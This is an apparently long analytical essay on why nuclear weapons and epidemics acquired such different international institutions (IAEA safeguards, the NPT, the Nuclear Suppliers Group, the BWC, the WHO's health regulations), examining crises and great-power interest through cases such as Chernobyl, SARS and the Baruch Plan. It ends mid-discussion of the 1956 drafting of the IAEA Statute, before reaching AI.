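# Why nuclear and pandemic risks got the institutions they did, and what could carry over to AI

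## What was built to govern nuclear weapons and epidemics

Epidemics and nuclear weapons both cross borders, and no state can protect itself from either by acting alone. Governments began negotiating over epidemics in 1851 and over nuclear weapons in 1946, and they created very different institutions for each. They set up an inspection agency for nuclear weapons, along with a nearly universal treaty, a group of exporting countries and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow. The world health body they set up for epidemics collects reports, issues warnings and coordinates help, but carries out almost no inspections.

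Political scientists use the word *institution* for a lasting set of agreed rules, whether or not an organisation runs them. The World Health Organization (WHO), which has a headquarters and staff, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which has no secretariat of its own, are both institutions. A *regime* is all the treaties, bodies and habits that together govern one problem. *Verification* is how states check that others keep an agreement, for example by satellite or through visiting inspectors.

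### The nuclear regime

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its founding treaty, the Statute (1956), commits it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The agency had 181 member states in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna* (2026). A board of 35 governors takes the main decisions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, notes that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the whole membership elects the other 22.

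The agency's main tool is *safeguards*, its system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material, but only in projects that the agency assists or where the states concerned have asked for safeguards. When inspectors find a breach, the board calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the board can cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back, and the members can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. The agency cannot impose sanctions or use force; those powers belong to the Security Council and individual states. In March 2026 the Director General of the IAEA (2026) told the board that Iran was admitting inspectors to sites left untouched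 by the attacks of June 2025, but withholding other reports and access that its agreement requires. The board could make that public and press Iran to comply, but it could not make Iran grant access.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this inspectorate for assisted projects into a worldwide one. It has 191 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs overview *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, on the terms set out in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom,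 France and China) do not have to accept these safeguards, and the IAEA checks only selected facilities there, under voluntary offers. The treaty has no penalties of its own, so a breach goes to the agency's board and from there to the Security Council.

By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, so its inspections also cover some states that are not members. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the system has a weak point because inspectors under a basic agreement work from what the state has declared. In the 1990s the agency learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. It responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and quicker access, but only in states that choose to accept it. About 140 had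 done so when Robichaud wrote in 2023.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1974 as the London Club and now includes some four dozen countries that export nuclear materials and equipment. Its guidelines on sensitive exports are voluntary, and members implement them through their own laws. The group has no inspectors, but its members can refuse to sell, which matters a good deal to a country that cannot make the equipment itself.

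The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, are bilateral, and no international organisation oversees them. The two states checked compliance with the first limits, in 1972, by *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's help. On-site inspections began in 1988 under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. START I, the first of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, took effect in 1994. It allowed routine visits, short-notice visits to suspect sites and, at certain plants, continuous monitoring of every vehicle large enough to carry a forbidden item. New START, in force from 2011, kept the visits but dropped the continuous monitoring. Wasil and colleagues describe a joint commission that handled disputes and decided only by consensus, so a party that refused to compromise faced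 little beyond the other's retaliation. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired in 2026.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a disarmament treaty concerned with disease, so it belongs partly to both fields. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and had 187 parties in 2024. It bans biological weapons for all its parties, including the great powers, but has no inspectors. Since 1987 the parties have been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. A support unit with three full-time staff handles the paperwork. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or take a complaint to the Security Council.

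The Soviet Union signed the convention and then broke it with a covert programme, Biopreparat, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned how large it was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting for the failure. That is probably part of the reason, but inspectors can also miss a hidden programme, as they did in Iraq.

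### The health regime

European states first met over cholera, plague and yellow fever in 1851, about a century before countries began cooperating on nuclear weapons. Fidler (2001), in *The globalization of public health*, dates the earliest treaty on infectious disease to 1892. Many sanitary conventions followed, and each covered only the states that joined it. The conventions had no enforcement body, so a government that ignored one risked protests and the quarantine of its ships. By 1947, Fidler reports, the US State Department was complaining that many states had only obsolete conventions to follow, or none.

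WHO was founded in 1948, after three earlier health organisations, and in 1951 its members replaced a patchwork of earlier rules with a single set, the International Sanitary Regulations. These became the International Health Regulations (IHR) in 1969, and member states rewrote them in 2005. The IHR bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time, which in practice has meant nearly every state. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. WHO may also take up reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them. It may declare an emergency and recommend non-binding measures, but it cannot send investigators without the government's consent, and the IHR set no penalty for hiding an outbreak.

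The newest piece is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding text that member states adopted through WHO on 20 May 2025. It cannot yet operate because its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) is unfinished. PABS would exchange samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens for a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Negotiators have worked on the annex since July 2025 without reaching agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Member states now aim to have it ready for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

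| Institution | Began | How others learn what a state is doing | What a state risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | Inspections, cameras, seals, samples | Loss of aid and membership rights; a report to the Security Council |
| NPT | In force 1970 | IAEA safeguards, for members without the bomb | The same report, and possibly UN sanctions |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Exporters exchange information | Refusal of sales |
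| US–Soviet arms treaties | 1972 | Satellites; on-site inspection from 1988 | Retaliation by the other party |
| BWC | In force 1975 | Yearly reports by the parties | Consultations; a complaint to the Security Council |
| Sanitary conventions | 1892 | Notices from governments | Protests and quarantine |
| WHO and the IHR | 1948 and 1951 | Notices from governments; outside reports that WHO asks them to confirm | Publicity |
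| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted 2025 | Not yet in operation | Not yet in operation |

### The puzzle

None of these bodies can force a defiant state to do anything. The nuclear side has a firmer route to punishment through the Security Council, which has authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but any permanent member can veto them. The nuclear and health bodies differ more in how they get information. IAEA inspectors enter plants, weigh material and compare the results with the operator's books, while WHO mostly relies on what governments tell it. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

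Death tolls and the divide between security and medicine don't fully explain which dangers got the strictest checks. Epidemics have killed many more people than nuclear weapons have, but nuclear weapons are checked more strictly. Biological weapons are also a security matter, and the treaty against them has no inspectors. Within the nuclear regime, the checks fall most heavily on states that have no bomb. A good explanation has to cover why there were inspectors in a Japanese power station and none in a Soviet anthrax plant.

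### How to test an explanation

A *founding condition* is a political or physical fact without which governments would not have created an institution, or would have given it a different form. Calling something a founding condition therefore means claiming that it was necessary. An inspectorate created in calm times, for example, would refute the claim that governments create inspectorates only after a crisis. The claim could still be true if a crisis led to no inspectorate, since that would show only that a crisis is not sufficient.

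Failed attempts matter because a researcher who looks only at existing institutions can't tell whether the features they share were also present in the failures. The comparison by Wasil and colleagues covers the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on arms exports. That selection suits their purpose of drawing lessons for the design of AI agreements, and it includes a treaty that failed to catch a massive violation. But governments concluded all five agreements, so the set contains little evidence about what it takes to reach one. That evidence has to come from cases like the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, or the protocol on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001. The PABS annex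 is a case still in progress.

It also helps to compare cases that are alike in most respects. Nuclear weapons and epidemics differ in so many ways that comparing the IAEA with the WHO can suggest explanations but can hardly decide between them. The NPT and the BWC are a better pair. They opened for signature four years apart during the Cold War, with the American, British and Soviet governments as depositaries for both, but only the NPT came with inspectors. The BWC can also be compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ordinary civilian industry could supply the makings of either kind of weapon, yet the chemical treaty has inspectors who can visit a suspect site at a few hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. This comparison is less clean because the chemical treaty took effect in 1997, and the end of the Cold War may explain as much as the difference between the weapons.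 A third option is to compare one institution at different times, such as the IAEA before and after the discoveries in Iraq.

There are few cases, and they are not independent of one another. Governments modelled the chemical weapons inspectorate on the IAEA, so its existence is partly evidence that diplomats copy what they know. It does not separately confirm whatever explains the IAEA.

Why governments founded an institution is also a separate question from whether it worked. Fidler judges that domestic sanitary reform did more than treaties to reduce infectious disease in many Western countries in the early twentieth century. As early as 1894, the bacteriologist Robert Koch dismissed the cholera treaties as superfluous. Robichaud, who likens the early NPT to a white picket fence, argues in Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because most governments weighed the benefits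 and drawbacks and decided against it.

Accounts of these institutions repeatedly mention five conditions that may explain them. The first is a crisis that frightened governments into acting. The second is the interest of the most powerful states, which may have wanted an institution for their own reasons. Third, states that accepted limits may have received something in return, such as reactor technology or vaccines. The fourth is the physical nature of what is being controlled, since inspectors can count or weigh some dangerous materials but not others. The fifth is secrecy, because monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets useful to an enemy. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off, and governments may accept inspectors only where inspections would expose few secrets.

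## Crises and the institutions that followed them

Of the five conditions, crisis appears most often in popular accounts. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that a stronger nuclear regime took three decades and "wake-up calls", including India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. People similarly credit SARS, a deadly new lung disease that spread from China in 2003, with prompting the 2005 rewrite of the International Health Regulations.

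The dates fit, but a good deal has to happen between a disaster and a treaty. Spelled out, the claim has four premises:

1. A disaster makes people demand rules that they did not demand before.
2. It changes what powerful states want, so that they stop blocking those rules.
3. Somebody already has a workable design.
4. Attention lasts until governments have signed.

Political scientists have two terms for such moments. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defines a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. A *critical juncture* is a short period in which the usual constraints on decision-makers loosen, so that their choices have unusually lasting effects. Critics of both ideas object that people identify these moments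 only after a treaty has come of them. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), argue that a juncture can also end without change. Birkland's definition avoids the problem too, since one can apply it without knowing the outcome.

| Event | What followed | Delay | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 1918 | No treaty | – | Conventions on cholera, plague and yellow fever |
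| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Washington–Moscow hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | American and Soviet proposals from earlier in 1962 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | Talks since 1958; American offers of the same ban |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Nuclear exporters' guidelines, November 1975 | 18 months | A list of sensitive exports; an American proposal for talks |
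| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Two IAEA conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |
| Gulf War and Iraq's hidden programme, 1991 | Controls on dual-use nuclear exports, early 1992 | About 1 year | Efforts through the 1980s |
| Gulf War and Iraq's hidden programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 6 years | No draft |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised IHR, May 2005 | 2 years | A revision under way since 1995 |
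| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | WHO Health Emergencies Programme, May 2016 | About 2 years | Recommendations from a 2011 review |

Most of these events led to an agreement, so they are better evidence of how long agreements take than of how often disasters produce them.

### Harm and demand

The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 fits the claim best. Monitors in Sweden picked up the fallout two days later, before Moscow had announced anything, so neighbouring governments had an obvious complaint. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call in government experts to draft two treaties, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* reports that experts from 62 countries had the drafts ready within five weeks. The agency's members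 adopted both on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification, which took effect a month later, set up a warning system for accidents that could send radiation across a border. Under the Convention on Assistance, states tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

Complaints from foreign governments mattered as much as fear in bringing about international conventions. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than a hundred thousand people fled the area. But very little radiation escaped, foreign governments had little reason to complain, and no convention followed.

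The influenza pandemic of 1918 is much harder to reconcile with the idea that a big enough disaster produces institutions. It killed tens of millions of people, by most estimates more than the fighting in the First World War, but no treaty came of it. Fidler's table of treaties on infectious disease between 1892 and 1951 lists 21, including two on dengue fever, one on diphtheria serum and one on treating merchant seamen for venereal disease, but none on influenza. The League of Nations did get a health organisation in 1923, but more because of typhus in eastern Europe than because of influenza.

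There are several possible reasons for the gap. *An Awkward Fit*, a history of international health politics, describes the sanitary conventions as aimed at well-defined pathogens that travelled mostly from Asia to Europe and North America. The remedy was prompt reporting and quarantine. In 1918, influenza travelled with troops among the rich countries themselves, and doctors did not know what caused it, since researchers first isolated a human influenza virus only in 1933. People pass influenza on within a day or two of catching it, so holding ships in port did little except in a few isolated places. Wartime censors also kept many early reports out of the newspapers. The pandemic barely met Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it struck nearly everywhere and went on for many months. After Chernobyl, diplomats could name a rule that would have helped, a duty to warn neighbouring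 countries. It is hard to name an equivalent for 1918.

### What powerful states wanted

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within ten months they had made two agreements. One created the hotline, a direct telegraph link between the two governments. According to the narrative published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), both sides had proposed rapid communications between heads of government before the crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union on 16 July. But each proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest.

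In December 1962, six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the American delegation at the disarmament talks in Geneva suggested that governments could adopt measures such as a direct communications link one at a time. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement for a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup and teleprinters at both ends. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* says the timing was no coincidence. That seems right, since messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive during the crisis.

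The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a less clear case. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), test-ban talks had been going on since October 1958, and Washington had floated this partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Moscow insisted on a complete ban, and talks on one kept failing over inspections. After the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev still refused the partial ban until the late spring of 1963. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese 2003) recounts that he accepted it on 2 July, and negotiators in Moscow then needed only ten days to agree on the text.

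It is hard to say how much of this was due to Cuba. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, dates the growth of trust between the two leaders from the peaceful end of the crisis. But people around the world had been protesting against fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Both governments were also thinking about China, which was close to testing its own bomb. Averell Harriman, who led the American side in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. These motives did not depend on the crisis, though it probably made them more pressing.

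Two earlier crises had set back the same talks. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences and hoped for a settlement at a summit in Paris. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended that hope. In September 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union broke a pause in testing that had lasted almost three years, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons over 1961 and 1962.

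So of the three crises, only Cuba helped. Perhaps this is because it frightened both governments with the same prospect, a war that neither intended, while the U-2 affair gave each a grievance against the other. But such explanations are easy to invent once the outcomes are known, and three cases are too few to test this one. Shared fear was not enough after Hiroshima, when the Baruch Plan failed.

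India's test of 18 May 1974 had a more lasting effect on American policy. India had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, with American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, had been dismissive of the NPT. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), he told Canada's foreign minister in June that American safeguards had also been "lousy", and in August he decided to bring the main nuclear exporters together. He does not seem to have been greatly alarmed. He told his staff that no new nuclear state would threaten the United States before it threatened fifty other countries, and he wanted those countries to share the work.

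France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, moved much less. French diplomats were afraid of joining what poorer countries would see as a "cartel". West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France, so Kissinger promised that the exporters would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep their meetings confidential. India's test led the exporters to meet, first in London in April 1975, and in November the seven founding members agreed on guidelines that required IAEA safeguards on the exported items. Canada wanted safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, but France refused, and the group could agree only to what its most reluctant member would accept.

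### Drafts that came before the disaster

After Chernobyl, experts wrote two treaties in only five weeks, and they had plenty of earlier work to draw on. The IAEA had a plan from 1959 onward for helping members after radiation accidents. Four Nordic countries signed a mutual-aid agreement with the agency in 1963, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements for others to use. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) grew out of a meeting of experts in June 1982. After the accident, governments turned much of this voluntary guidance into legal duties.

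Governments were slower to accept outside rules on how to run power stations, which demanded more of them than promising to notify their neighbours of an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary safety standards for reactors since the 1970s, but governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident.

The Indian test explains the urgency behind the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but here too the officials who responded already had a plan. Papers published by the National Security Archive show that an American interagency committee proposed talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can be used to make bomb material, on 25 March 1974, eight weeks before the test. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, traces the idea to a later discussion between Kissinger and his planning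 staff on 31 July. Another group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, had meanwhile drawn up a "trigger list" of items that a country should export only under safeguards, and the new group adopted it with additions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created* gives the test as the reason for the meetings, since it showed that technology sold for peaceful purposes could be misused.

SARS is the clearest example in health. WHO's members had already asked for new international health regulations in 1995 (Hardiman 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). By then the old ones covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and they restricted surveillance to what governments reported (Baker and Fidler 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). As part of the revision, WHO set up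 the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which was running before the new regulations existed. David Heymann, who had led WHO's work on infectious disease, told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that the network proved useful against SARS.

The negotiations sped up only after the SARS outbreak. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly set up a working group to finish the revision by 2005. Its chair, the Irish diplomat Mary Whelan, recalled in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2011) that the economic threat had focused attention, since one case in any city was enough to deal a major blow to its commerce. The Assembly adopted the text on schedule, on 23 May 2005. SARS had killed fewer than 800 people, a tiny number compared with the 1918 influenza pandemic, but governments already had a half-finished text and an economic reason to complete it.

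The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people. WHO learned of it in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August. Critics blamed the delay on WHO's weak emergency staff and shrunken budget. In May 2016 the World Health Assembly approved a Health Emergencies Programme with its own budget and a single chain of command. Some of the ideas behind the reform dated from 2011, when a committee reviewing the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic recommended a reserve of health workers and a $100 million contingency fund. Members did little about either until Ebola, and WHO then created such a fund in 2015. The reform was also relatively easy to agree on because it reorganised WHO's own staff and asked governments for money, but did not require them to admit inspectors.

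No draft of the Additional Protocol existed when the crisis came. The IAEA had missed Iraq's weapons programme even though some of the work went on in buildings next to those it was inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes this to the standard agreement, which essentially limited the agency's access to certain points in declared plants. The agency acted quickly where its existing powers allowed a remedy. In 1992, for example, its board changed when and how governments had to report the designs of their plants.

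New powers took much longer. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) gives the dates. In December 1993 the agency's staff presented a study called Programme 93+2, which was meant to yield proposals by early 1995. They gave the board a first draft protocol in December 1995. Representatives of 61 states went through the text article by article between July 1996 and April 1997, and the board approved it on 15 May 1997.

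In the table, every agreement with an earlier proposal or negotiation behind it came within about two years, while the Additional Protocol, which had no draft, took six. This pattern is suggestive, but the Additional Protocol also required more of governments than a hotline or an accident notice did, so it might have been slow even with a draft. Researchers who look for a forerunner after the event will also usually find one, because there are proposals for almost everything. The evidence is better where the earlier work had official standing before the disaster, as with the IAEA's accident guidelines and the revision of the health regulations.

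Birkland found a similar pattern in the United States, where earthquakes led to more serious discussion of policy in Congress than hurricanes did. He attributed this to an organised community of earthquake scientists and engineers who had proposals to offer.

### Attention after the crisis

By 1997 most newspaper readers had probably forgotten how Iraq had fooled the inspectors. Work on strengthening safeguards continued because the IAEA's board discussed them at almost every meeting, its staff kept producing papers, and the United States backed the effort at the highest level. Rosenthal and colleagues add that new worries about North Korea helped, and that Iraq's defeat left it unable to obstruct the discussions. The nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT exempts from inspection, also agreed to accept parts of the Additional Protocol.

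The long negotiation did weaken the protocol. The agency had proposed that governments report both imports and exports of sensitive equipment, with checks on the reports. The final protocol covers only exports, has no systematic checks on the reports, and leaves out *dual-use* items, which have industrial as well as nuclear uses.

Attention to India's test did not last as long. The exporters' group held its last meeting of the decade in September 1977, and its guidelines became public in early 1978. Stewart shows that several members wanted to continue meeting. But France feared the reaction of developing countries, and the new American president, Jimmy Carter, was more interested in stopping reprocessing plants through other talks.

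As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices that can run the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Because no group was meeting, they approached other supplier governments one at a time, and controls on such goods spread slowly and unevenly.

The exporters met again in The Hague in March 1991, after more than thirteen years. Stewart names the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main reason, but the IAEA did not make its first inspection under the ceasefire until May, so the war itself and what governments already knew of Iraq's purchases must have mattered a good deal. A working group drew up controls on dual-use goods in only four meetings over nine months. Its chair, Carlton Thorne, later said that the problem was not a sudden discovery, and that the war had given an existing initiative the support it needed. In 1992 the exporters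 also adopted a rule that France had blocked in 1975, requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. By then the Cold War was over and France was joining the NPT, so the rule probably owed as much to those changes as to Iraq.

An agreement can also reduce the public attention that produced it. Kimball and Boese argue that the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended most open-air explosions, the most visible and hated part of the arms race, and so removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support by promising vigorous underground testing. The great powers tested underground for three more decades, and the complete ban that negotiators finished in 1996 has never entered into force.

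### How much time a crisis saves

Governments can write nuclear treaties without a crisis to prompt them. In 1972 the IAEA issued recommendations on guarding nuclear material against theft. NPT members took up the idea of a treaty in 1975, and negotiators completed the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979. Watanabe mentions no accident or theft that prompted it.

It took fifteen years, however, to turn the recommendations into a treaty, which entered into force in February 1987. The Convention on Early Notification was in force six months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Negotiations on the health regulations had run for eight years when SARS appeared and took only two more to finish. In each of these cases, little-known officials and technical experts did most of the thinking in quiet years, and the disaster led governments to adopt their drafts.

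## Why the nuclear powers wanted an inspectorate and a treaty

Hiroshima frightened people everywhere, and within eight months American officials had drafted a plan for an international authority to control atomic energy. Governments still could not agree on how to control it in 1946, because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted its own bombs more than it wanted the authority. Yet both helped to found the IAEA in 1957, and in 1968 they presented the NPT together.

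To call state interest a founding condition is to claim that an institution appears only when every state able to block it expects to gain more from it than from acting alone. Which states can block it depends on the project. In 1946, no scheme could have worked without the United States, which had the only bombs, or the Soviet Union, which could refuse to let inspectors in. The claim easily becomes circular, since one can always say that a government that signed must have seen some advantage in signing. Testing it requires separate evidence of what governments wanted, such as their internal papers or their behaviour when their interests changed.

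### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded that inspection alone could not work.

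*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) explains why inspection would be difficult, and many of its reasons concern people more than physics. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to look for bad intentions inside legal plants. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the workers as well as the meters. Able scientists would not want the job. Inspectors also could not look for a process that nobody had told them about.

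The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material, and do its own research. Countries would keep safer activities, such as research reactors, under licence. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever the country's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would get them all.

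The consultants wrongly assumed that uranium was scarce enough to control at the mine, and that chemists could "denature" fissile material so that it would fuel a reactor but not a bomb.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority, but in his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded swift punishment for any country that broke the rules. He also wanted to suspend the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members over such punishment: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The United States would wait until the control system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

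The order of the steps was probably the greatest obstacle for Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would have had to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, and the United States could then have withdrawn and kept both its bombs and the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time, saying that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

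The dispute over the Security Council veto mattered less, though it got more attention. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it even if that power vetoed action in the Council. But Baruch had told the American public so often that ending the veto for treaty violations was important that he could hardly give up the demand.

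On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out control afterwards. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with anything to destroy, would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a veto. In June 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspection of declared mines and plants, which was fairly close to what the IAEA later did. Most of the commission thought this too weak because nations would still own the plants.

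Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. Many American officials supported international control only as long as they had to give up little. Wu (1972), in a study of the Baruch Plan written for Congress, explains that the army was demobilising fast and the United States was using the bomb as a substitute for troops. American officials also expected their monopoly on the bomb to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

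Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

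Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb, a problem that goodwill might not have solved. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran made these difficulties worse. Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances might have, such as two superpowers of equal strength or a Soviet Union content with second place. Historians know the American side much better than the Soviet one, so nobody can rank these causes with confidence. But the evidence that each government preferred its own bomb comes from what officials wrote and did, not from the outcome of the vote.

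### An agency both could accept

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and other countries were learning to build reactors. On 8 December that year, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers should each give some uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store it and share it out for farming, medicine and electricity. He said an advantage of the plan, soon known as Atoms for Peace, was that it could begin without first settling the dispute over worldwide inspection.

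The proposal suited American interests. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The IAEA historian Röhrlich adds, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, that Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers, turn public attention away from weapons and shape the new international order. She observes that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

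The Soviet Union at first refused to take part. Molotov wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, and he warned the Americans in 1954 that power reactors make plutonium, which could be used in bombs. He had a point, as Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, lists India and Pakistan among the countries that accepted peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. But Washington said it would found the agency with or without Moscow, and in 1955 the Soviet Union joined the talks. Had it stayed out, the West would have run the agency and the United States would have received all the credit for helping poorer countries.

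Twelve governments met in Washington in February 1956 to draft the agency's Statute. Eight were Western states with uranium or nuclear expertise, and the others were the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. Before the meeting, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, Harold Stassen, argued in a memorandum that the American priority should be to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. He evidently did not expect the agency to stop every programme. Röhrlich quotes the memorandum in Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews of recent work on nuclear history.

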